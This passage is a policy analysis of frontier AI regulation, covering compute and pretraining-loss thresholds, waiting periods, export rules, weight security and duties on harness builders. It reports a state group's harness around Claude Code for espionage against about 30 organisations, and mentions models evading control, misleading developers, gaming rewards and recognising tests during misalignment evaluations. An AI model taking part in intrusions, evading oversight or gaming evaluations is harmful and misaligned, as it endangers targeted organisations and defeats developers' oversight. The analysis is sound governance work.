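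The original developer still has to consider what others may build with its model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A large developer's risk assessment should therefore cover harm that its model could foreseeably help cause inside a customer's harness.

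The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which complicates how it applies to retrieval memories. The risk probably does not count if the model only repeats a published paper supplied by its memory, but it may count if the model combines many papers into expert guidance that nobody has published.

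### Revenue tests, incident reports and audits

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. From January 2027, the Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

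The revenue tests do not extend the rules to companies below the compute threshold. California applies its revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model, to determine which of them have the heavier duties. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under SB 53, whatever harnesses it sells.

Once a company is covered, though, several duties can apply to changes that don't alter the weights. Large developers in California must assess the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally and send the state summaries, normally every three months. If a developer builds a research harness that only its own staff use, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it deploys nothing to a third party, but its next assessment of internal use should cover the harness.

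The duty to report an incident depends on what happened, not on which part of the system changed. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an agent escapes its developer's control and injures someone, the developer must report it even if the cause was a bad lesson in the agent's saved notes. However, the definition is narrow, and loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. For models below the threshold, the law encourages reports but does not require them.

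Illinois's annual audits could help where a developer decides for itself which changes are substantial. An auditor can ask which tools and memories the company has added since the last audit and whether it followed its own framework. The audits will help less if the framework mentions only new training.

The three laws may also differ on harm that passes through a customer's software. California's standard is whether the model would materially contribute to a foreseeable risk. While RAISE was still a bill, Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* described the bill's standard as narrower, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording would make it harder to hold a developer responsible for harm that occurs through an unusual harness a customer built.

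### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. The bill, as described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine developers and their frontier models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report a danger on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks. The department would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington before the government could block a model's release. Because this test concerns what a model could do, an evaluator could consider how it performs in a strong harness. A harness that a customer builds after the release would come too late to affect the decision on whether to block it.

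Public debate has mostly been about which developers such a law should cover. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the one in SB 53. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the lower figure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would apply to less capable ones. He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers.

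Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued for the lower threshold by disclosing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers usually keep such figures secret. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes training after the first stage. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. Even so, the disclosure weakens Sacks's comparison, because at least one leading developer has advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute he cited.

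McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold might not have made that incident reportable in California. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from it, so the developer would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition.

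Whether Sacks is right about small firms depends largely on whether a law keeps a revenue test. At the cost Heim and Koessler estimated, many start-ups could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and the burden could be serious if the full duties applied to all of them. Under California's revenue test, a small developer above the compute threshold would have to publish short transparency reports and report incidents, but would not need a framework or regular risk summaries. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

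California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place independent evaluators inside large developers, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A federal law could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

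A threshold of 10^25 would bring in many more models that customers could extend with powerful harnesses, but not the example model.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that training compute has become a poor guide to ability even before anyone adds a harness. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure based on what training achieves, the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure the loss, the developer gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next:

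loss = −(1 / N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

perplexity = exp(loss)

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.07, and the perplexity is 2.9. Both fall as predictions improve.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction drives most advances in AI and that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Loss can serve as an early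 warning because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold does not capture.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. The company's latest internal model reached 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, OpenAI would reach that range two to four months after the November model, so a first limit would have to come quickly to make any difference at OpenAI.

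Setting the same loss limit for every developer would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code and split text into tokens differently. A total loss of 2 on a word averages 1 per token if the word is split into two tokens, but 0.5 if it is split into four. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

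### Similar loss and different ability

Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his own company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, partly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures behind this argument. The capability index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI developed to combine results from many tests:

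| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses can be compared only between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's index is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in the same data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they were released almost three years apart.

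Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise their reported loss, for example by changing how training ends or by measuring the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a higher one would do a company little harm, whereas worse scores on tests of useful ability would hurt its sales. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could do it deliberately. He also thinks that any limit on pretraining alone is insufficient.

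The third objection is that a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores in harmful ways. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, on four models that went through later training together. Scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence that larger base models are safer. The largest model also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

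Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Waiting periods and California's SB 27

Other proposals restrict what a developer may do with a model after training it. A waiting period would delay a company's use of its newest model for AI research, to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested allowing only models that had finished training about nine months earlier to be used for AI research. It argued that this would also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to share their goals.

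*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among its five principles for federal legislation. A week later, on 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker announced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill with a waiting period. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

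The bill would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain its two main limits:

- **Waiting period:** For a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could train it further, test it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.
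- **Compute cap:** The developer could spend no more than a set percentage of its compute on frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.

The bill does not yet specify the length of the waiting period or the percentage for the cap. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it, see its exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP as a major weakness. They think a newly trained model below that threshold may already outperform the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would allow. A company could then do its research with the smaller model and avoid both limits.

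### What a new harness does to each measure

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights fixed and builds a better harness for its research agents. The effects in this table are inferences from how each measure works, not official interpretations:

| Measure | What determines it | Effect of a new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The base model's predictions on held-out text | None |
| Capability index | The finished model's test scores | Rises if the tests use the harness and it helps |
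| SB 27's waiting period | The date the weights last changed | Does not restart |
| SB 27's compute cap | The share of compute spent on frontier research | Depends on how much compute the agents use |

Measuring the loss of the whole system would not solve the problem, as retrieval memories show. The store in the Wikitext-103 experiment lowered the loss by about 0.15, but Geng and colleagues found that stores of this kind did not improve reasoning. A limit on the system's loss could therefore block a memory that adds little dangerous ability and allow a harness that adds a lot.

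A capability index can reflect the effect of a harness, but only the harness that testers use. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. If a developer measured its model once and later improved the harness, the recorded index would be out of date.

The waiting period gives developers a reason to make improvements outside the weights. If the period lasts 90 days and a model's weights last change on 1 March, the developer can use the model for AI research from 30 May. If the developer then introduces a much better harness on 1 June, it can use that at once, but if it merges even a small adapter into the weights that day, it must wait until 30 August. Keeping the adapter in a separate file might avoid the delay, depending on whether regulators count its parameters as part of the model's weights.

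This gap could be large, since the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled a frozen model's SWE-bench score by changing only the harness. Under SB 27, a developer might be unable to use a new model to write such a harness during the waiting period, because that could count as automating frontier research. But the developer could still have people or an older model write it, so that it is ready the day the period ends.

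One practical reason to tie the waiting period to the weights is that an auditor can check whether a weight file has changed by comparing its digital fingerprint with an earlier one. Harnesses and saved notes can change many times a day, so if every change restarted the waiting period, it would never end. A rule could restart it only after a large improvement in ability, but someone would then have to test the system regularly.

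The compute cap covers research agents more directly because running them counts as research compute. It limits how much compute they use but not how much they achieve. A harness such as LATS, which calls its model many times per problem, would reach the cap quickly. Written lessons that save an agent steps, as in the invoice example, would let a company do more research within the same cap.

SB 27 contains two provisions that could cover such improvements. The first would require very large developers to publish reports on their models' capabilities, their compute use and the results of surveys on how much AI speeds up their employees' work. A harness that made researchers much faster should show up in those surveys even if no weights changed. The bill would not require independent verification of the reports until October 2028. The second provision would allow the Office of Emergency Services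 to limit the rate of AI progress in other ways from July 2027. The office could use that power to limit tested ability, but it would then have to decide which tools and memories a model should have during the tests.

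## Export rules and weight security, tested against a 2025 espionage campaign

Export rules limit where a model's weights may go, while SB 27 would limit what a developer may do with a model after its weights change. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. The next administration stopped enforcing it four months later, before companies had to comply.

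### Licences for closed weights

The requirement was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also restricted exports of AI chips. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences.

The rule applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. It covered weights produced in the United States and weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export controls. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions and did not keep them in China or another country of concern. BIS would normally have refused a licence to most other recipients.

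BIS chose to control weights because they are hard to produce and easy to copy. Training takes thousands of advanced chips for months, but a thief can send the finished file anywhere. BIS argued that a hostile government with a model's architecture or "ancillary code" could not use the model without its weights. That is true of any one closed model, but a harness can run with many models, so someone who obtains the code can pair it with an open-weight model instead.

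The definitions left out most external components. The rule controlled a model's parameters, which it defined as any value learned during training. An adapter for a covered model would therefore arguably have needed a licence, even if it was stored in a separate file. A search index, a harness or a file of saved lessons contains none of the model's parameters. BIS also placed no new restrictions on API access, so this rule would not have stopped a customer abroad from attaching all three to a covered model.

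No existing model met the threshold when the rule came out, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Based on the figure Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 would not have met it either.

### The exemption for published weights

A developer could still publish the weights of any model, however much compute it had used. BIS judged that the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones.

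A company could also train published weights further and keep the result private. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. Even 2 × 10^25 operations is more than three times the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter example model, and about 90,000 times the compute for its trillion-token search index.

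The threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. BIS exempted closed models trained with less compute than was needed to match the most capable open-weight model, because nobody would have a reason to steal a weaker model. A closed model could therefore become exempt once an open-weight model matched it.

Harithas (2025) criticised the incentive this created. Developers outside the favoured countries who trained a model on American chips might need a licence to export its weights. They could avoid the licence by publishing the weights, but that would also make the weights available to the governments the rule was meant to exclude.

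### What remains of the export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would repeal the rule and issue a replacement. It told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

By mid-2026 BIS had neither repealed nor replaced the export rule. In February 2026 it sent the White House a draft regulation that would repeal parts of the rule, but it withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The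 law firm Pillsbury therefore considers the export rule still legally in effect. It warns that a company that ignores the rule takes some risk, because the government has five years to act on a violation. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that BIS does not enforce the rule in practice.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving a foreigner remote access to software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill had not become law by late June, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

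On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department acted as if it already had this power. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models, even through an API or as an Anthropic employee in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter was new in controlling the models themselves instead of their weights and in treating access as an export. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

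The department withdrew the controls at the end of June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying exports of the two models no longer required a licence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable was available worldwide again.

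While the letter was in force, it affected external components much more than the 2025 rule would have. A harness a customer had built around Fable stopped working because the model no longer responded, regardless of what the harness contained or how much compute had gone into training.

The withdrawal left no enforced American licence requirement aimed specifically at model weights or API access. Older controls on chips still apply, and the department could send another company a similar letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the letter to Anthropic had not needed review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has challenged the letter in court as beyond the government's powers.

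### RAND's five security levels

An export licence does not stop a thief. The research organisation RAND set out in 2024 how well a developer would have to protect its weights against attackers with different resources. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one below:

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
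|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

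Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 kinds of attack that a developer has to defend against. It summarizes a RAND report co-written by the chief executive of Irregular, a security company. Among other measures, RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights in only a few closely monitored places, reducing the number of staff who can reach them, and hardening every interface through which they could leak. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest security level into a standard that companies can adopt.

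Leading developers generally do not claim publicly to have reached any of these levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most of them had nearly completed SL2 and were moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. If this one person's estimate is right, most leading developers could not count on stopping even a routine operation by a major state.

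### The campaign against about 30 organisations

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a state-sponsored group was using Claude for espionage. The group could use the model through ordinary accounts, so it did not need to steal the weights.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese group the company calls GTG-1002. The group built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

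Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at roughly four to six important decisions in each operation, so the estimate doesn't mean the campaign could have run without them.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the operators had to check its results. The harness relied mainly on security tools that anyone could download, and added the coordination that let a small team attack many organisations at once. These details come from Anthropic, which could examine the group's use of Claude but not everything the group did elsewhere.

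Anthropic's threat intelligence team spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign and closed accounts as it identified them. The company notified affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, the company also added classifiers, programs that flag suspicious use.

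Claude's weights never left Anthropic's control, so better weight security would have made no difference to the campaign. Nor would the 2025 export rule, because it did not restrict API access. Anthropic could intervene because the harness had to send every request for the model's next step to servers Anthropic controlled. The company could search those requests for signs of an attack, link accounts that belonged to the same operation and refuse their requests.

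This control worked only after some of the damage was done. Closing an account does not recover stolen data, and the group still had its harness, which it could use with new accounts under other names or connect to a different model.

### Open-weight models and the gap behind closed ones

If the group had used an open-weight model, there might have been no account to close. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, points out that developers who publish weights cannot withdraw access or moderate how people use the model. Removing the weights from a download site does not help either, because people who already have them can share them.

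The group would have needed its own computing power. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, or 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Holding them in memory would take about 40 NVIDIA H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each, or about 10 if the group compressed the parameters to half a byte each. A state-sponsored group could afford either. If it rented the chips, the cloud company might notice the attack and cut it off, but nobody could do so if the group owned them.

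Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can also keep using the same version indefinitely, so the lessons a harness has saved about that model's mistakes stay useful. An API provider can retire a model or add new safeguards, and a harness built for the old version may then work less well.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In January 2025, BIS attributed closed models' lead to their developers using more computing power for training and keeping some algorithmic advances to themselves. Neither advantage keeps a given model ahead permanently, because other developers can later train with more compute and find similar methods. Once an open-weight model is as good at hacking as Claude was in September 2025, a similar group could download it and run its harness without needing an account that the model's developer could close.

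A short gap between closed and open-weight models would also have weakened the 2025 export rule, because a new closed model would have needed a licence only until an open-weight model caught up. Chinese open-weight models would have counted too, and most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight, according to multipliercg.

The US government has continued to treat open weights separately. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the process apparently excludes open-weight models.

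### Why the weights still need protection

The campaign illustrates how weight security preserves a provider's ability to find and stop misuse, even though it did not test that security. If the group had stolen Claude's weights, it could have run the same harness on its own machines, and Anthropic would have seen no requests and had no accounts to close.

In the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic used this control to make two models unavailable worldwide, including to every harness that customers had built around them. Moonshot AI could not do the same with Kimi, even if a government ordered it to. But such control can be crude, because Anthropic had to cut off its American customers to exclude foreign ones.

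Guarding a model's weights helps only temporarily, because open-weight models eventually catch up. Even a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, since defenders can use the stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model that nobody can switch off. The benefit also depends on how well the provider monitors its customers. If Anthropic had protected its weights perfectly but not monitored how accounts were being used, the group could have continued its campaign.

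### Protection for harnesses and memory stores

The 2025 rule imposed detailed security conditions on data centres that stored covered weights. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, requires operators to keep the weights on dedicated devices and to monitor how much data can leave through each interface. The strictest conditions apply to any interface through which someone could extract all the weights within six months.

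This approach relies on the weights being a very large file. The example model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so extracting them in six months would take a steady flow of about 9 kilobytes per second. Many external components are much smaller. The table shows how long it would take to copy some of them at the same rate, assuming four bytes per token for the playbook:

| File | Size | Time to copy |
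|---|---|---|
| Example model's weights | 140 gigabytes | 6 months |
| Search index for 1.9 billion passages | 456 gigabytes | 20 months |
| One of KOFF's subject modules | 360 megabytes | 11 hours |
| Image mapping for the example model | 17 megabytes | 32 minutes |
| Playbook of 86,000 tokens | 0.34 megabytes | 39 seconds |

Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's network could protect a large index as well as it protects weights, but a playbook is so small that it would be copied out before anyone noticed. The developer would have to protect the playbook in other ways, such as restricting which employees and programs can open it.

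The rule came closest to covering such components by requiring the same high security for "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training". A secret method for training adapters might qualify, but a harness that runs a finished model and the lessons it saves probably would not. RAND's security levels are also about weights, although some of the measures, such as vetting staff, would protect other files on the same systems.

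A developer could guard its harness and memory stores as closely as its weights. This is practical for a research harness that only the developer's staff use. It is much harder for a product such as a coding agent, because the harness often runs on the customer's computer, so the customer has the code. Customers also keep their own memory stores, often with less security than an AI developer has.

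Secrecy is most useful for components that are hard to rebuild, such as a playbook that took thousands of attempts to write. It would have done little to prevent the 2025 campaign, because the attackers built their own harness, mostly from public tools. Separate export controls on hacking software may apply to some harnesses, but they would hardly restrain a foreign group that writes its own code.

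## Proposals to govern systems, organisations and cloud services

Anthropic could stop the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers' harness depended on the company's servers. No rule required anyone to examine the harness. In a June 2026 position paper, Goemans and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider how governments and companies could deal with additions such as harnesses. They use the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard later training. They argue that as these gains grow, pre-release tests become a less reliable guide to what people will do with a model.

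### Inference, systems and asset gain

Inference gain comes from using more compute each time a model runs, for example by generating many answers and combining them. With one such method, an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer's safety testers have a limited budget, so an attacker who uses more compute on each task may find abilities they missed. Inference gain also narrows the lead of closed models, which makes their safeguards less useful, because an attacker whom a closed model refuses can run an open-weight model for longer instead.

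Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts and harnesses. Goemans and colleagues also include fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, so the term covers more than additions to a frozen model. They think most systems built on advanced models do not change the risk much, because standard tools are now widely available. Some systems go further. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google built Big Sleep itself, but outsiders have built similar systems, and a developer may not find the best harness for its model before release.

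Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data, unpublished research on pathogens or specialised military equipment. Testers cannot measure the effect of material they are not allowed to see. Evidence of how large this gain could be is indirect. Goemans and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. But those improvements came from fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence of what secret documents would add to a frozen model. Asset gain also concerns few actors, since most people have no such assets.

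Two hypothetical cases help compare the proposed remedies. In the first, a biotechnology company connects a model to a search tool for its unpublished laboratory results. In the second, a small security firm builds a harness for finding flaws in software. Both use a model that another company developed, without changing its weights.

### Better tests and monitoring after release

Some remedies leave responsibility with the model's developer. No developer can find the limit of what a model could ever do, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing only what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A developer might anticipate the security firm's harness by giving three engineers a month and a fixed compute budget to build the best harness they can. The laboratory search is harder to anticipate because the developer does not have the results. The developer could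 arrange joint tests with the company, or with a government agency if the material is classified. Such tests are expensive, and a result from one organisation's data may not apply to another's.

Developers could also watch benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, and retest their released models when they find one. If someone published a much better harness for finding software flaws, a developer could try its model in that harness and tighten its safeguards. This would not reveal the biotechnology company's search, which is private. The developer of an open-weight model could discover a danger this way, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

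Forecasting might give earlier warning. It looks most promising for inference gain, because performance tends to rise predictably as a model uses more compute. Harnesses improve less predictably, and for secret assets even today's gain is difficult to estimate.

### Duties on the builders of systems

Under what Goemans and colleagues call system governance, a company that makes a model much more capable by building a system around it would take on part of the responsibility. The security firm would test its harness for misuse and add safeguards, and the model's developer would explain what its own tests had covered. The biotechnology company would have similar duties only if its search made the model much better at something dangerous. Regulators would have to find these few systems among very many harmless ones.

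In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider whether the law should put duties directly on such builders. Their term "downstream developer" covers anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model, including by adding a harness, so it is much broader than the EU's term "downstream modifier". They estimate that there are thousands of downstream developers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

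The main argument for placing duties directly on builders is that a regulator could act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer to respond. Without such duties, a builder could undo protections that the law required the original developer to add. Clear duties would also help careful builders know what the law requires of them, and even a simple register would help regulators learn who is modifying models and how.

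However, the compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules. A regulator would need many more staff to supervise thousands of builders. Builders may also be unable to comply. The security firm can test its harness, but if it reaches the model only through an API, it may know little about how the developer trained the model or which safeguards the model has.

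The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. The developer might have to vet customers, watch for prohibited changes or leave a margin of safety in its tests. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but most of these measures do not work for open-weight models. A developer might also respond by banning useful modifications or storing its customers' conversations for long periods. Tort law, which lets injured people sue, does not require a list of forbidden modifications, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and it can be hard to prove which company caused the harm.

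Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. If harm from modified models continued, regulators could add direct duties for some builders, using three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the builder knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
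3. Does the builder have another reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk?

If the answer to the first question and at least one of the others was yes, the builder would have to register, then show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had reduced it. One reason to suspect a risk would be that the modified model was much better at tasks in a dangerous field. These duties could apply to the security firm if it used a leading model, even if it had trained nothing. They might also cover the laboratory search, depending on what the results were about.

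Another possible reason is that the modification used a lot of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest the compute limit could start at 10 per cent of the threshold for regulating original models. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 10^24 FLOP, about 4,500 times the compute needed for the trillion-token search index. The test would therefore have to cover retrieval memories and harnesses on the basis of their effects.

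However, the first question makes coverage depend on the compute threshold again. If the rules covered only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, nobody who extended the 70-billion-parameter example model would have duties, whatever the result could do. Williams and colleagues accept that a weaker model could become dangerous if someone improved it enough. They leave such models out because they want the new duties to support the existing rules, not extend them to more models.

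### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as organisations. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. The exact figure matters less to them than the shift from regulating models to regulating companies. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

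Much of the case for these proposals is that it is hard to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing models. Requiring a new safety report for every small change to the weights or the harness would create an unmanageable amount of paperwork, but any looser definition could miss a change that matters. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. For example, lawmakers would have to decide how to count a failed training run, or the compute used by a model that keeps learning after release.

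A company-based rule could avoid these definitions. A large developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models or systems. It would also report any decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it described the decision as releasing a model or as connecting an existing one to a new system. A large developer that built the laboratory search or the security harness would have to report the addition if it brought such an increase, even though no weights had changed.

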